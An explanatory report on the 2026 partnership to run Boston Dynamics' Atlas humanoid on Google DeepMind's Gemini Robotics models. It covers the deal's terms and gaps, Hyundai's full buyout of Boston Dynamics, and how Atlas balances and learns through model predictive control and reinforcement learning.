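# The Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind partnership to run the Atlas humanoid on Gemini Robotics models

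## What Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind agreed in January 2026

On January 5, 2026, the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the AI lab Google DeepMind announced a partnership to run Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, on DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models. These models produce plans and movements from camera images and instructions in words. The partners want Atlas to do industrial work, first in car factories. Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker that controls Boston Dynamics, hosted the announcement at its press event in Las Vegas, a day before the CES technology fair opened.

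Alberto Rodriguez, who directs the work on Atlas's behavior at Boston Dynamics, and Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, presented the partnership on stage. In the written announcement from Boston Dynamics (2026), Rodriguez said that the company had needed a partner to help it establish "new kinds of visual-language-action models for these complex robots", and that nobody was better suited than DeepMind. Parada was more tentative in her written statement, saying that DeepMind's team wanted to "explore what's possible with their new Atlas robot" while it developed new models. She was more ambitious on stage. According to Bizhankook's *Giving Robots a Google Brain* (2026), she said DeepMind hoped to build the best robot model in the world, one that people could teach much as they teach another person and that would keep improving with experience. Neither speaker gave a date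 or performance target for these aims.

WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026) reported that an engineer remotely piloted the Atlas prototype that got up from the floor, walked around and waved on stage that day. The demonstration therefore did not test the Gemini Robotics models. The new product version, which the partnership covers, appeared only as a static model.

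Boston Dynamics, of Waltham, Massachusetts, has built mobile robots for more than thirty years and sells two of them, the four-legged inspection robot Spot and the warehouse robot Stretch. It deployed more than 500 robots in 2025 and took in about $130 million, according to Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*. Robert Playter was its chief executive at the time of the announcement; Rohit Prasad, who had helped build Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, took up the post on October 7, 2026, as the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in 钛媒体's *谁在改造波士顿动力？*

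Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and develops Gemini, a general model that handles text, images and other kinds of data. According to TechSpot, Demis Hassabis, its chief executive in January, wanted Gemini to serve many robot manufacturers, much as the Android operating system runs on many brands of phone. Koray Kavukcuoglu has since taken over as chief executive, and gave his first interview in that role for The Information's *In Robotics, Google Goes Android to Tesla’s Apple*.

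Hyundai Motor Group makes cars under the Hyundai, Kia and Genesis names and employs about 250,000 people. Bizhankook put the group's stake in Boston Dynamics at 87.6%. Google once owned Boston Dynamics.

### One task and the words for it

Suppose a factory worker tells a robot to take a car part out of a bin and put it on a rack. This is close to the first job Hyundai plans to give Atlas, parts sequencing, which means sorting parts into the order in which the assembly line will need them. Hyundai plans to start this work in 2028 at its plant near Savannah, Georgia. Crowe reported that Boston Dynamics had already completed a trial of parts sequencing for Hyundai when the partnership began. The company had also invited *60 Minutes* to watch the robot learn factory work, which CBS News covered in *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*.

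Factory bins, racks and aisles suit human bodies, so a robot with human proportions can use them without modification. "The world is built around humans," Nik Noel, the company's head of marketing, said in an article that appears in Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage*. This is a stronger reason for human reach and height than for legs, since a wheeled base with an arm might carry the same parts across a flat factory floor. Alex Panas, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey who helped lead a robotics panel at CES, told reporters that the right machine may look humanoid in some uses and not in others.

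A degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move, usually at a single joint, such as the bending of an elbow. The new Atlas has 56, according to a separate release on the robot from Boston Dynamics (2026). Only six numbers are needed to describe the car part's place on the rack, three for its position and three for the way it is turned. Atlas can therefore put the part in the same slot using a great many postures, but some of them would tip the robot over or drive its elbow into the rack. The control software has to choose among the possible postures continuously while the robot moves.

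An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its own shape, joints and sensors. Skills learned on one embodiment do not automatically work on another. The joint angles that bring a table-mounted arm to the bin would put Atlas's hand somewhere else, and unlike the arm, Atlas has to keep its balance.

The rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next is its policy. In the usual notation,

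a = π(o, ℓ)

where o stands for the observation (camera images, joint positions), ℓ for the instruction, a for the action and π for the policy. An engineer can write a policy by hand: move to this point, close the fingers, lift. That works for as long as every part lies exactly where the engineer expected it. Developers can instead have a computer learn the policy from examples, and one way to get examples is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, often through a virtual-reality headset. The person guides the robot from bin to rack many times while a computer records the images and the movements, and training then adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements by itself. Parada set the limits of this method quite wide. A robot "can learn almost anything you can consistently demonstrate through teleoperation", Crowe quotes Parada as saying, with an exception for tasks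 that call for sensors the robot lacks. But real-world data is expensive to collect, and Parada said that DeepMind was looking for ways for Atlas to learn without having met every object beforehand.

DeepMind addresses that cost with foundation models, which are large models that developers first train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A policy trained only on recordings of one bracket may fail on a different bracket. Gemini has learned from many kinds of text and images, so a robot model built on it can connect the word "rack" with what a rack looks like before it trains on any recordings from a car plant. A foundation model that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Rodriguez calls these "visual-language-action models".

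### From the instruction to the motors

The Gemini Robotics family divides the work between two kinds of model. Google's *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models* compares the division to the two things a person needs for a task, the ability to understand and decide and the ability to act. An embodied reasoning model, or ER model, covers the understanding and deciding. It interprets the scene, plans the steps and calls other programs, but does not itself drive the motors. The VLA covers the acting. The Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with Google DeepMind* (2026) illustrated the pair with household waste: one model supplies the local sorting rules, and the other moves the fingers that put each item in the proper container. A humanoid needs a further layer underneath, the whole-body controller, which is fast software that turns desired motions into joint commands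 while it keeps the robot balanced. The chain then runs:

instruction → ER model → VLA → whole-body controller → motors

In the factory example, the worker asks for the next part to go on the rack. The ER model locates the bin and the rack in the camera images. If it needs to find out which part comes next, it can call on other software. Boston Dynamics' Orbit software connects Atlas to the systems that factories use to manage production and stock. The ER model then passes the VLA one step at a time, such as "pick up the black door handle". The VLA combines that step with the latest images and produces a short series of movements, such as reaching for the handle, closing the fingers and lifting the arm. The whole-body controller works out what every joint must do to follow those movements, including the hips and ankles, because a heavy part at arm's length pulls the robot forward. The motors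 move the joints, the cameras and joint sensors provide new readings, and the cycle repeats.

If the handle slips, either model can help correct the error. The VLA can try a different grasp based on new images. The ER model can also evaluate how an action is progressing, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas*. If it judges that the step has failed, it can order the step again.

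In January the partners did not publish how they would divide control on Atlas, and connecting the VLA to the whole-body controller was the hard part. The newest Gemini Robotics models were then at version 1.5, and on humanoids DeepMind's models had so far moved only the upper body, for work at a table. Lifting a part out of a low bin and walking it to a rack takes arms, waist and legs together. Rodriguez's request for "new kinds" of VLA makes sense given that gap. DeepMind did not present its first model to control entire humanoids, Gemini Robotics 2, until July 30, 2026, when it also reported that the model could adapt to a completely new embodiment with a few hours of data (Google DeepMind, 2026). A newer VLA followed on November 10, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called the company's most capable.

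### The parts of the agreement

The partnership combines several undertakings, some of which require more from the two companies than others. The most limited is to integrate Gemini Robotics models into Atlas, and in the announcement even this is only an aim. DeepMind also offers to work with other robot makers to adapt existing models to new robots.

To develop new models, the two companies agreed to conduct joint research at both of their sites. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) described the purpose as faster research on AI models that control complex robots in "high-impact tasks", while Boston Dynamics referred to a wide variety of industrial tasks. The joint research would start "in the coming months", or "this year" according to the subheading of the announcement reprinted in Pipeline's *Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind Form AI Partnership* (2026). The Asia Business Daily added a third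 location, the Robotics Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) in the United States, where Hyundai planned to train and test Atlas.

Boston Dynamics also promised to ship fleets of the new Atlas to DeepMind and to RMAC. It said that these deliveries would take up all its deployments for 2026 and that further customers would follow in early 2027, but it did not say how many robots it would ship. The deliveries matter for the research because DeepMind's staff can record demonstrations and test new policies in their own laboratory, on the robot that will run them.

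The partnership starts with car manufacturing. Playter called factories such as Hyundai's a perfect place to deploy robots that are "able to use their hands to manipulate any object". Parada described the car industry as a starting point and said DeepMind intended to expand to more and more applications. Both remarks come from TechSpot's account, which draws on Playter's interview with Wired.

Boston Dynamics' announcement names only Atlas as the robot to receive the models, but TechSpot reported that Gemini Robotics would go into Spot as well. It also reported that Atlas robots running on Gemini would soon attempt a range of manufacturing tasks in Hyundai's car factories. Such trials would be consistent with Hyundai's plan for Atlas to train extensively in the group's manufacturing environment before starting regular production-line work in 2028. However, neither Boston Dynamics nor Hyundai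 announced a date or a factory for tests with DeepMind's models.

### What the companies did not disclose

In their January announcements, the companies did not say what the partnership costs or who pays whom. Boston Dynamics listed DeepMind beside Hyundai as a destination for its 2026 robots, "with additional customers to follow next year", which suggests that it counts DeepMind as a customer. The companies have not disclosed whether DeepMind buys the robots, rents them or receives them in exchange for its models. They also set no end date or milestones. The years 2028 and 2030, which often appear in coverage of the deal, come from Hyundai's plan for its factories.

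They also did not say whether the agreement is exclusive, though how both have acted gives some indication. According to Axios' *Google looks to give AI its arms and legs* (2025), DeepMind already had a partnership with Apptronik, a Texas company that builds a rival humanoid, and in March 2025 Boston Dynamics was one of several early testers of DeepMind's robot models, alongside Agile Robots, Agility Robotics and Enchanted Tools. In July 2026, six months into the partnership with Boston Dynamics, DeepMind was offering its newest VLA to early-access partners in general.

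Boston Dynamics was also working on AI with Toyota Research Institute, and on Atlas with its founder Marc Raibert's Robotics and AI Institute, in a separately announced project on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Crowe wrote in January that it was unclear how the DeepMind deal would affect these two relationships. Hyundai's vice chair, Jaehoon Chang, assigned robot foundation models to Google and areas such as digital twins (detailed simulations of factories) to the chipmaker NVIDIA, and said the group remained open to more partners. A general exclusivity clause is hard to reconcile with these arrangements, though a narrow one covering, for instance, only the models that the two teams develop for Atlas would be consistent with them.

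The announcements also do not say who owns the data and the resulting models, and that ownership may turn out to be worth more than any fee. Everyone involved expects to learn from the same robots. Playter spoke of collecting data from robots at work in car manufacturing and using Gemini in the process. Hyundai plans to retrain its robots continuously on recordings from RMAC and from its factories, and one of its manufacturing executives, Woong Jae Lee, said at the event that no company has more real-world data. TechSpot reported that data from Boston Dynamics' robots would in turn improve Gemini. If DeepMind may use recordings from Hyundai's plants to train the models it offers to everyone, Apptronik and other competitors of Atlas could benefit. Only Atlas would benefit if Hyundai or Boston Dynamics has reserved the recordings for its own use, and DeepMind would have less from the work to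 offer its other partners.

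## Google's sale of Boston Dynamics and its return as a partner

Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013 and agreed to sell it in 2017. Ten years before the partnership, it still owned the company and would not have had to negotiate over Atlas or its data. Google has now returned to the business through DeepMind's models, supplying part of the software while Hyundai carries the cost of Boston Dynamics.

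### Three owners in eight years

Boston Dynamics began in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Vimal (2026) in *Hyundai plans full ownership of US robotics firm Boston Dynamics*. Google bought it for an undisclosed sum in December 2013, while buying a series of robotics companies. In March 2016 Bloomberg reported that Alphabet, by then Google's parent company, was trying to sell it. Alphabet's executives wanted revenue from the group's businesses and doubted that Boston Dynamics would have a marketable product within a few years. They had some reason for doubt, since the company did not put its Spot robot on general sale until 2020.

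SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, announced in June 2017 that it would buy Boston Dynamics and Schaft, a Tokyo company that also built walking robots for Alphabet. The companies again did not disclose the price. SoftBank's shares rose by as much as 7.9% on the news, to a 17-year high, according to Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017). SoftBank described smart robotics as "a key driver of the next stage of the information revolution", but it gave up control of Boston Dynamics within four years.

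Hyundai Motor Group agreed in December 2020 to pay $880 million for 80% of Boston Dynamics, which valued the whole company at $1.1 billion. WardsAuto mistakenly gives that valuation as the price of the 80% stake. According to Woo's *Hyundai Motor Acquires 'Boston Dynamics' for 960 Billion KRW*, the group's chair, Chung Euisun, paid about 240 billion won of personal money, a quarter of the purchase price, for 20% of the company. The sale closed in June 2021, so some accounts date it to 2020 and others to 2021.

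SoftBank kept the other 20% and said in its notice of the sale that it would book the shares as an investment at fair value (SoftBank Group, 2020). The contract also included a put option, which gave SoftBank the right to make Hyundai's side buy its remaining shares if Boston Dynamics did not list on a US stock exchange.

### The purchase of the last shares in 2026

Boston Dynamics had still not gone public when the option approached its deadline of July 20, 2026. In June, the South Korean newspaper Maeil Business reported that SoftBank wanted to use the option and that Hyundai would pay $325 million, according to Reuters (Jin and Lee, 2026, *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's remaining stake in Boston Dynamics for $325 million*). Hyundai confirmed SoftBank's notice on July 16. The purchase was not complete at that point. Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said its shareholders were still reviewing their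 rights and obligations, with approvals and settlement to come.

Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company, disclosed the completed purchase in a quarterly filing on November 17. Citing the filing, Byun (2026), in *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reported that the shareholders had exercised all the options during the third quarter and that Chung and the group's companies now held 100%. The purchase therefore closed between mid-July and the end of September. WardsAuto dates full ownership to July, the month of SoftBank's notice.

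Hyundai did not disclose the terms in July. Most estimates of the price were around 500 billion won, the figure given in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026). According to the Glovis filing, an additional 1.08% of Boston Dynamics cost Glovis 46.5 billion won, or about $34.8 million. At the same rate, SoftBank's entire 9.65% stake would have cost about $311 million, close to the $325 million that Maeil had reported.

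The existing shareholders planned to divide SoftBank's shares in proportion to their own. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*, gave the expected result:

| Shareholder | Before the purchase | After the purchase, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| HMG Global (a joint investment company of Hyundai Motor, Kia and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis) | 56.4% | 62.5% |
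| Chung Euisun, personally | 22.6% | 25% |
| Hyundai Glovis | 11.25% | 12.5% |
| SoftBank | 9.65% | none |

"Full ownership by Hyundai" thus includes a quarter stake that Chung owns personally. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026) put his total personal investment, including the latest purchase, at about 800 billion won. Hyundai Motor, the listed carmaker, held only 28% through HMG Global before the purchase, according to Herald Business. These holdings create a possible conflict of interest. When Hyundai's factories buy or rent Atlas robots, the carmakers' other shareholders bear part of the cost, while a quarter of any profit at Boston Dynamics goes to Chung, who chairs the group.

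Hyundai explained to Nam that the purchase should bring faster decisions and execution. Removing the last outside shareholder also simplifies a future stock market listing. Investors expect a listing around 2028, but Hyundai said that "nothing has been determined". Kia's president, Song Ho-sung, had earlier told investors that the group had not decided on a date or on whether to raise outside money.

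SoftBank's exit is some evidence that Boston Dynamics will not list soon. As Nam pointed out, a shareholder who expected an early listing would probably have kept the shares. Lee put the market's valuation of Boston Dynamics at around 30 trillion won, which would make SoftBank's stake worth about 2.9 trillion, almost six times what it seems to have received. SoftBank may have thought such valuations were inflated. It may also have had no buyer at that price for a minority stake in an unlisted company, and after July 20 it would have lost its guaranteed buyer.

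### Revenue, losses and new capital

All of these valuations depend on robots that Boston Dynamics has yet to sell in quantity. Crowe reported that the company's 2025 revenue of around $130 million came from Spot and Stretch, so Atlas contributed nothing. A valuation of 30 trillion won, or about $20 billion, is more than 150 times that revenue. Even at the price SoftBank apparently accepted, the company is valued at about $3.4 billion, which is 26 times its revenue and three times its 2020 valuation.

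Boston Dynamics has a long record of losses, "thirty years" of them according to the headline of 钛媒体's article on the buyout. Byun named profitability as a key hurdle now that Hyundai has full control. Crowe reported the company's 2025 revenue but not its profit or loss, though the owners' payments give some idea of how much cash it needs. SoftBank's stake shrank from 20% to 9.65% as the company issued new shares and Hyundai's side invested more. If SoftBank neither bought nor sold any shares, the total number roughly doubled.

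Glovis invested 63.1 billion won in Boston Dynamics in the first half of 2026. If Chung and HMG Global contributed in proportion to their holdings, and SoftBank contributed nothing, Boston Dynamics raised about 500 billion won in those six months, more than two and a half times its 2025 revenue.

Some new capital pays for growth rather than covering losses. In June Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that it would spend $100 million to turn a large building in Waltham into a center for robot manufacturing, training and AI research. It expects to move in starting in mid-2027 and to create 1,250 jobs by 2033, with a $25 million award from the state of Massachusetts. Hyundai's planned robot factory will need more money.

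To justify that spending, Boston Dynamics needs customers outside the group that owns it. In November, it agreed with one possible customer, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, to test whether Atlas can work in semiconductor production. The South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) reported that on-site trials would follow in 2027. Any large sale of robots would be a separate decision.

### How the companies came back together

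The renewed relationship began in March 2025, when DeepMind introduced the first Gemini Robotics models and Boston Dynamics became an early tester of Gemini Robotics-ER, the reasoning model. The testing committed neither company to much, because Boston Dynamics could try the model's image interpretation and planning without giving it control of a robot's motors, and DeepMind had other testers.

Aaron Saunders stepped down as chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics in November 2025, after nearly two decades at the company, and joined DeepMind as vice president of robotics hardware engineering. The partnership followed less than two months later. Whether or not Saunders helped arrange it, DeepMind gained an executive who had overseen the technology of the robots it was about to receive. His hardware title is a little surprising at a laboratory that wants to provide software for other companies'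 machines. DeepMind may want the expertise to test and adapt its models on many different robots, which would not require it to build its own.

Robert Playter, who had joined Boston Dynamics in 1994 and led it since 2019, stepped down as chief executive on February 10, 2026, five weeks after presenting the new Atlas in Las Vegas. His last day was February 27, and the company said he was retiring (Wessling, 2026, *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*). Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive and still held that title when the company announced its Waltham expansion in late June. The search for a permanent chief executive ended when Rohit Prasad arrived in October.

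DeepMind has also replaced Demis Hassabis with Koray Kavukcuoglu, so both companies have changed chief executives since they announced the partnership. Prasad's background could affect the partnership's future. Playter spent three decades working on walking machines, while Prasad worked on voice assistants and AI models at Amazon. Prasad's AI experience makes him better placed to judge what DeepMind delivers, and also to decide that Boston Dynamics should build more of it in-house.

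### Owning a robot maker and supplying one

If Alphabet had kept Boston Dynamics, it would now be paying the costs that Hyundai and Chung cover. It would also own the robots, have first access to the data and receive any gain from a stock market listing. As a supplier, DeepMind does not pay for factories, spare parts or repair crews, but it cannot decide how many Atlas robots Boston Dynamics builds or whose models the company installs next.

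In exchange, DeepMind is free to work with other robot makers. Hassabis's comparison with Android implies a single layer of intelligence for robots of every make, and The Decoder described the Gemini Robotics models as generalists that work across different robot platforms. One version runs on the robot's own computer without a connection to a data center, which removes an obstacle for factories that do not want to depend on a network. This business is easier to build without owning a robot maker. If Google still owned Boston Dynamics, Apptronik or Agile Robots, a German manufacturer that also tested Gemini Robotics-ER early, would have more reason to hesitate before sharing its designs and recordings with Google.

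Google, however, has a financial interest in Apptronik, whose humanoid competes directly with Atlas. It took part in the $350 million funding round that Apptronik announced in February 2025, and DeepMind is also the company's technical partner. Apptronik's humanoid has since gone into a factory trial. Each additional partner gives DeepMind another robot on which to test whether skills carry over, and spreads the cost of developing the models over more robots.

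DeepMind's main risk is that a model that works tolerably on every robot could lose, on the robots that matter most, to one that a manufacturer designs for its own machine with full access to the motors and all the data. DeepMind also depends on its partners to find buyers. If humanoids turn out to be too slow or too expensive for car plants, better models will bring in little revenue.

Boston Dynamics has a more immediate need. "The work left to automate is difficult because the tasks vary so much," Playter told Crowe, and named AI as the answer. Programming thousands of slightly different jobs by hand would soon cost more than the robot saves. Training a general model from scratch would be very expensive for a company of this size, but Boston Dynamics can instead adapt one that Google already pays to develop.

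Playter thought the company's advantage was its team that installs, services and repairs robots for customers. He said most other humanoid companies were giving demonstrations or selling robots as platforms, "hoping someone else solves the applications". On this view, Gemini is one component of the product, and Boston Dynamics keeps the customer relationship and the knowledge of the job. The plan's weakness is that competitors can buy the same component. Phone makers that use Android compete on hardware, service and price, and many earn little. If Gemini Robotics becomes equally common, Boston Dynamics will have to charge for a stronger body, better balance or more reliable service. Its work with Toyota Research Institute gives it another source of models, and therefore some bargaining power.

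### Hyundai's dependence on outside models

Hyundai has spent heavily to control the rest of Atlas's production and use. It owns Boston Dynamics and the car plants where Atlas will start work, and the head of its car company, Jose Muñoz, told investors that the group would be "building, deploying, even financing robotics at scale". But DeepMind would supply the model that could determine how many jobs Atlas can do. If DeepMind raised its price, withdrew a version or gave priority to another robot, Hyundai would probably have to retrain Atlas on a different model and retest each task before returning the robot to the production line.

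In a New Year's address for 2026, quoted by Lee, Chung called the group's vehicles, robots and manufacturing data "a powerful competitive advantage that global technology companies cannot easily replicate". The argument is good as long as Hyundai controls the data, but the January announcements left open whether it does.

Hyundai is also keeping other options open. *'車·로봇 넘어 도시도 AI 지능화' ..현대차그룹, 실리콘밸리서 비전 구체화* (김, 2026) reports that the group has a contract with Nvidia for 50,000 Blackwell processors and intends to use AI in its cars, robots and factories, and eventually across whole cities. That many processors would let Hyundai train large models of its own. Nvidia also develops foundation models for humanoid robots, so it could replace DeepMind as well as supplying hardware.

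Hyundai and Kia's separate Robotics Lab is developing a two-armed robot independently of Atlas. Newspim called this a two-track strategy in September and listed perception AI, self-driving for mobile robots and control of two arms among the fields involved. Through the lab, Hyundai has engineers who understand such systems, though a model that can run a humanoid would take much more work than a two-armed robot.

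In July 2026, half a year into the partnership, Hyundai announced that it would deepen its cooperation with Nvidia, DeepMind and Waymo (신, 2026, *정의선, 제조·로보틱스·데이터 결집···피지컬 AI 시대 선언*). Like DeepMind, Waymo belongs to Alphabet. It operates driverless taxis, so Hyundai relies on the same American group in two of its most important new businesses. This also gives Alphabet a reason to treat Hyundai well, because a dispute over robots could damage Alphabet's driverless-car business.

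Hyundai has become more dependent on outsiders in one respect. It has sold SoftBank the Robotics and AI Institute, Boston Dynamics' partner in its work on reinforcement learning for Atlas. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics set up the institute under Raibert in August 2022, with more than $400 million in funding, to work on what Hyundai Motor Group (2022) called cognitive AI, athletic AI and organic hardware design. Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Robot Report article, reported the sale as complete on November 24, on undisclosed terms. The Technology Express had earlier put the planned price at around $100 million, less than a quarter of the $424 million that Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis had invested.

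The South Korean newspaper Edaily (2026) described the sale, together with the purchase of SoftBank's last shares in Boston Dynamics, as the end of a reorganization around commercial robots. That focus makes sense for a group that wants Atlas in its factories by 2028 and has already paid for years of research. But Hyundai sold a laboratory that worked on basic robot intelligence in the same year that it turned to DeepMind for Atlas's models. Any further work by the institute on Atlas will require cooperation between Hyundai and SoftBank, which no longer owns shares in Boston Dynamics.

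## The Atlas robot and how it keeps its balance

Any model that Hyundai installs in Atlas, from DeepMind or another supplier, has to control the same body. The product version stands 1.9 meters tall and weighs 90 kilograms, according to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026). It can lift 50 kilograms briefly and 30 kilograms repeatedly, or 20 kilograms with one hand. Boston Dynamics also lists a reach of 2.3 meters, which, given the robot's height, is more likely to be the highest point its hands can touch than the length of an arm.

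Atlas's joints can turn all the way round. The robot can rotate its torso by 180 degrees to put a part down behind it, where a person would have to move their feet. This saves steps between a bin and a rack. Because people can't move this way, the robot cannot learn everything its body can do from recordings of human movement.

Cameras give the robot a view in all directions, and its fingers and palms have touch sensors. Nvidia chips do the computing on board, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Atlas works at temperatures from -20 to 40°C. Its IP67 protection rating means dust cannot get in and the robot should survive brief immersion in shallow water. Boston Dynamics says customers can spray it or wipe it down, but IP67 alone does not cover pressure washers, because the rating system tests water jets separately.

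The hands have changed with almost every version. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* described an earlier gripper with three fingers, seven degrees of freedom, touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palm. The product version arrived in January with a four-fingered hand. In October, the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported that a newer hand, about the size of a human one and with 13 degrees of freedom, could drill holes in wood and tighten nuts with its fingertips.

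*How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes Rodriguez's remark to the magazine IEEE Spectrum that "hands are a ruthless design trade-off." More joints in the same space mean smaller motors and thinner parts, which break more easily. According to the magazine, hands built this way are usually fragile, expensive or both, and for now are good only for research and demonstrations. Drilling and tightening nuts are evidence of the new hand's dexterity, but only months of factory work can test its durability.

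### Three robots called Atlas

Boston Dynamics has used the name Atlas for three quite different robots, so a video of "Atlas" may show one the company no longer uses.

| Version | Body | Public demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic Atlas, retired by April 2024 | About 82 kg in 2016 | Parkour, dancing, throwing a tool bag onto a scaffold |
| Electric prototype, introduced in April 2024 | 1.75 m, 90 kg, 50 degrees of freedom | Breakdancing and a cartwheel (March 2025), sorting roof racks at a Hyundai plant (October 2025), live appearance at CES (January 2026) |
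| Product version, introduced in January 2026 | 1.9 m, 90 kg, 56 degrees of freedom | Static display at CES, lifting a small refrigerator (2026) |

The first version of Atlas used pressurized fluid to drive its joints, and ZME Science reported that it could get up after a fall. Boston Dynamics wrote in its history of the robot that it switched to electric motors because they are simpler, quieter and more efficient. The company also promised that the electric Atlas would be stronger and have a broader range of motion than the hydraulic one, according to Quartz's *Boston Dynamics reveals fully electric robot Atlas*.

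The electric prototype did the acrobatics covered in *Boston Dynamics' new Atlas can breakdance, crawl and do a cartwheel* (Jud, 2025). It also did the only factory work in the table. The Decoder reported that it sorted roof racks for the assembly line on its own at Hyundai's plant in Georgia. The product version weighs the same but is 15 centimeters taller and has different joints and hands, so the prototype's factory results do not necessarily apply to it.

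### Center of mass, support and contact

A robot standing still stays upright as long as its center of mass, the average position of its weight, is above its support area, which is the area a rubber band would enclose if stretched around both feet on the floor. The floor pushes up on the soles, and these forces together act like a single force at one point, the center of pressure. This point is always inside the support area because the floor can only push a foot up, not pull it down. If the center of pressure would have to be outside that area to keep the robot balanced, the robot starts to tip over the edge of its foot.

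Once the robot moves, its acceleration matters too. The simplest model treats the whole robot as one mass at a constant height:

p = x − (h/g) · a

Here p is the center of pressure, x is the horizontal position of the center of mass, h is its height, a is its horizontal acceleration, and g is the acceleration of gravity. If Atlas's center of mass is one meter above the floor and the robot brakes at 1 m/s², the center of pressure has to be about 10 centimeters ahead of the center of mass. A robot that stops abruptly therefore needs a foot out in front.

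Now suppose Atlas takes a 30-kilogram part from a bin and holds it 60 centimeters in front of its ankles. If its own center of mass was above the ankles before, the combined center of mass moves forward by

(30 × 60) / (90 + 30) = 15 centimeters

which is most of the way to the toes of a human-sized foot. To bring the combined center back over its ankles, the robot has to shift its own body 20 centimeters backward. The total force on its feet meanwhile rises by a third, from about 880 to 1,180 newtons, and moves toward the toes. This happens quickly, because the bin supports the part until the moment it comes free.

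The support area stays the same unless the robot moves a foot, but much less of it remains in front of the center of mass. Atlas may therefore need to step forward or place one foot ahead of the other before it lifts. Holding the part only 30 centimeters away would halve the shift, which is why people carry heavy boxes against their chests. The feet can also slip on an oily patch of floor, even when the center of mass is in the right place.

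### Planning a moment ahead

The whole-body controller has to find joint movements that respect all these limits. On the hydraulic Atlas, Boston Dynamics used model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short time ahead and then keeps replanning. The controller contains a mathematical model of the robot. From the robot's measured state, it searches for the actions that should give the best result over the next moments, carries out the first of them, measures again and repeats the search. In symbols, it solves

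minimize Σ cost(xₖ, uₖ), subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

where xₖ is the robot's state at step k, uₖ the action and f the model that predicts the next state. The cost rises as the robot strays from its task. Further conditions rule out impossible contact forces and joint positions.

Engineers do not have to prepare a separate movement for every situation, because the controller can adapt existing ones. *How Boston Dynamics makes Atlas run, flip & vault* (Marion, 2021) described a library of template motions whose force, posture and timing the controller adjusted as the robot moved. A template for jumping off a 40-centimeter platform also worked for a 52-centimeter one. However, the controller could not take the robot from a fast forward jog into a backflip.

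For parkour and dancing, Atlas's controller modeled only the robot's total center of mass and inertia. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* describes how engineers added the motion of every joint, the momentum of every body part and the forces between the robot and its load so that Atlas could handle heavy objects. The controller could then shift the robot's weight back before a heavy lift, instead of reacting only after the robot began to tip. In tests, Atlas jogged over boxes while carrying a 15.9-kilogram bar. In a simulation, a basketball struck Atlas at 20 meters per second while it stood on one foot, and the robot stayed up if it was holding a long pole but fell without one.

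MPC depends on the accuracy of its model. A simple model leaves out details that matter, and a very detailed one may take too long to compute. Boston Dynamics says a wrong prediction "usually means falling over". In a factory, a prediction could be wrong because a bin is fuller than expected. One advantage of MPC is that engineers can understand and debug it fairly easily, as Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* notes about the company's four-legged robot.

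### Practice in simulation

With reinforcement learning, most of the calculation happens before the robot starts work. Training runs a control policy in simulation, scores its results with a numerical reward and gradually adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi described in *Training a Humanoid Robot for Hard Work* how they taught the product version of Atlas to squat, pick up a small refrigerator and carry it to a colleague.

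The engineers began with an animation of the movement, which let them use postures no human demonstrator could adopt. The reward favored movements that stayed close to the animation and kept the refrigerator in the right position in the robot's grip. Simulated pushes and pulls disturbed the robot and its load. The engineers trained the policy for millions of simulated hours on many processors in parallel, varying the refrigerator's weight, the friction of the floor and the strength of the motors. They then tested it on the real robot and used the results to adjust the training.

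The policy had to adapt to the refrigerator's weight using measurements of the robot's joints and posture, because a camera cannot show how heavy a closed refrigerator is. Training covered loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms), but the real robot moved more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms), with loose objects shifting inside. This is good evidence that the policy could handle conditions outside its training. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that Atlas learned the move "very consistently", but they gave no success rate, and the policy worked with only one kind of object. Boston Dynamics wants to train and deploy new behaviors in as little as a day, but this one took longer.

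Simulated practice is useful only if the simulation resembles the robot. The product version of Atlas has just two types of body actuator (the units that turn its joints), and both rotate, which makes them easier to simulate accurately. The engineers could train a policy one day and test it on the robot the next.

In November 2026 they tested this match on an Atlas with scooter wheels instead of feet. Andy Wu, the controls engineer who made the swap, represented each wheel in simulation as an ankle that could spin without end. In training, Atlas learned to dash sideways by rolling on its wheels, which surprised Wu. The real robot also completed a full-turn jump on its first attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). Boston Dynamics built the wheeled version to push the motors and the controller to their limits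 and does not plan to sell it.

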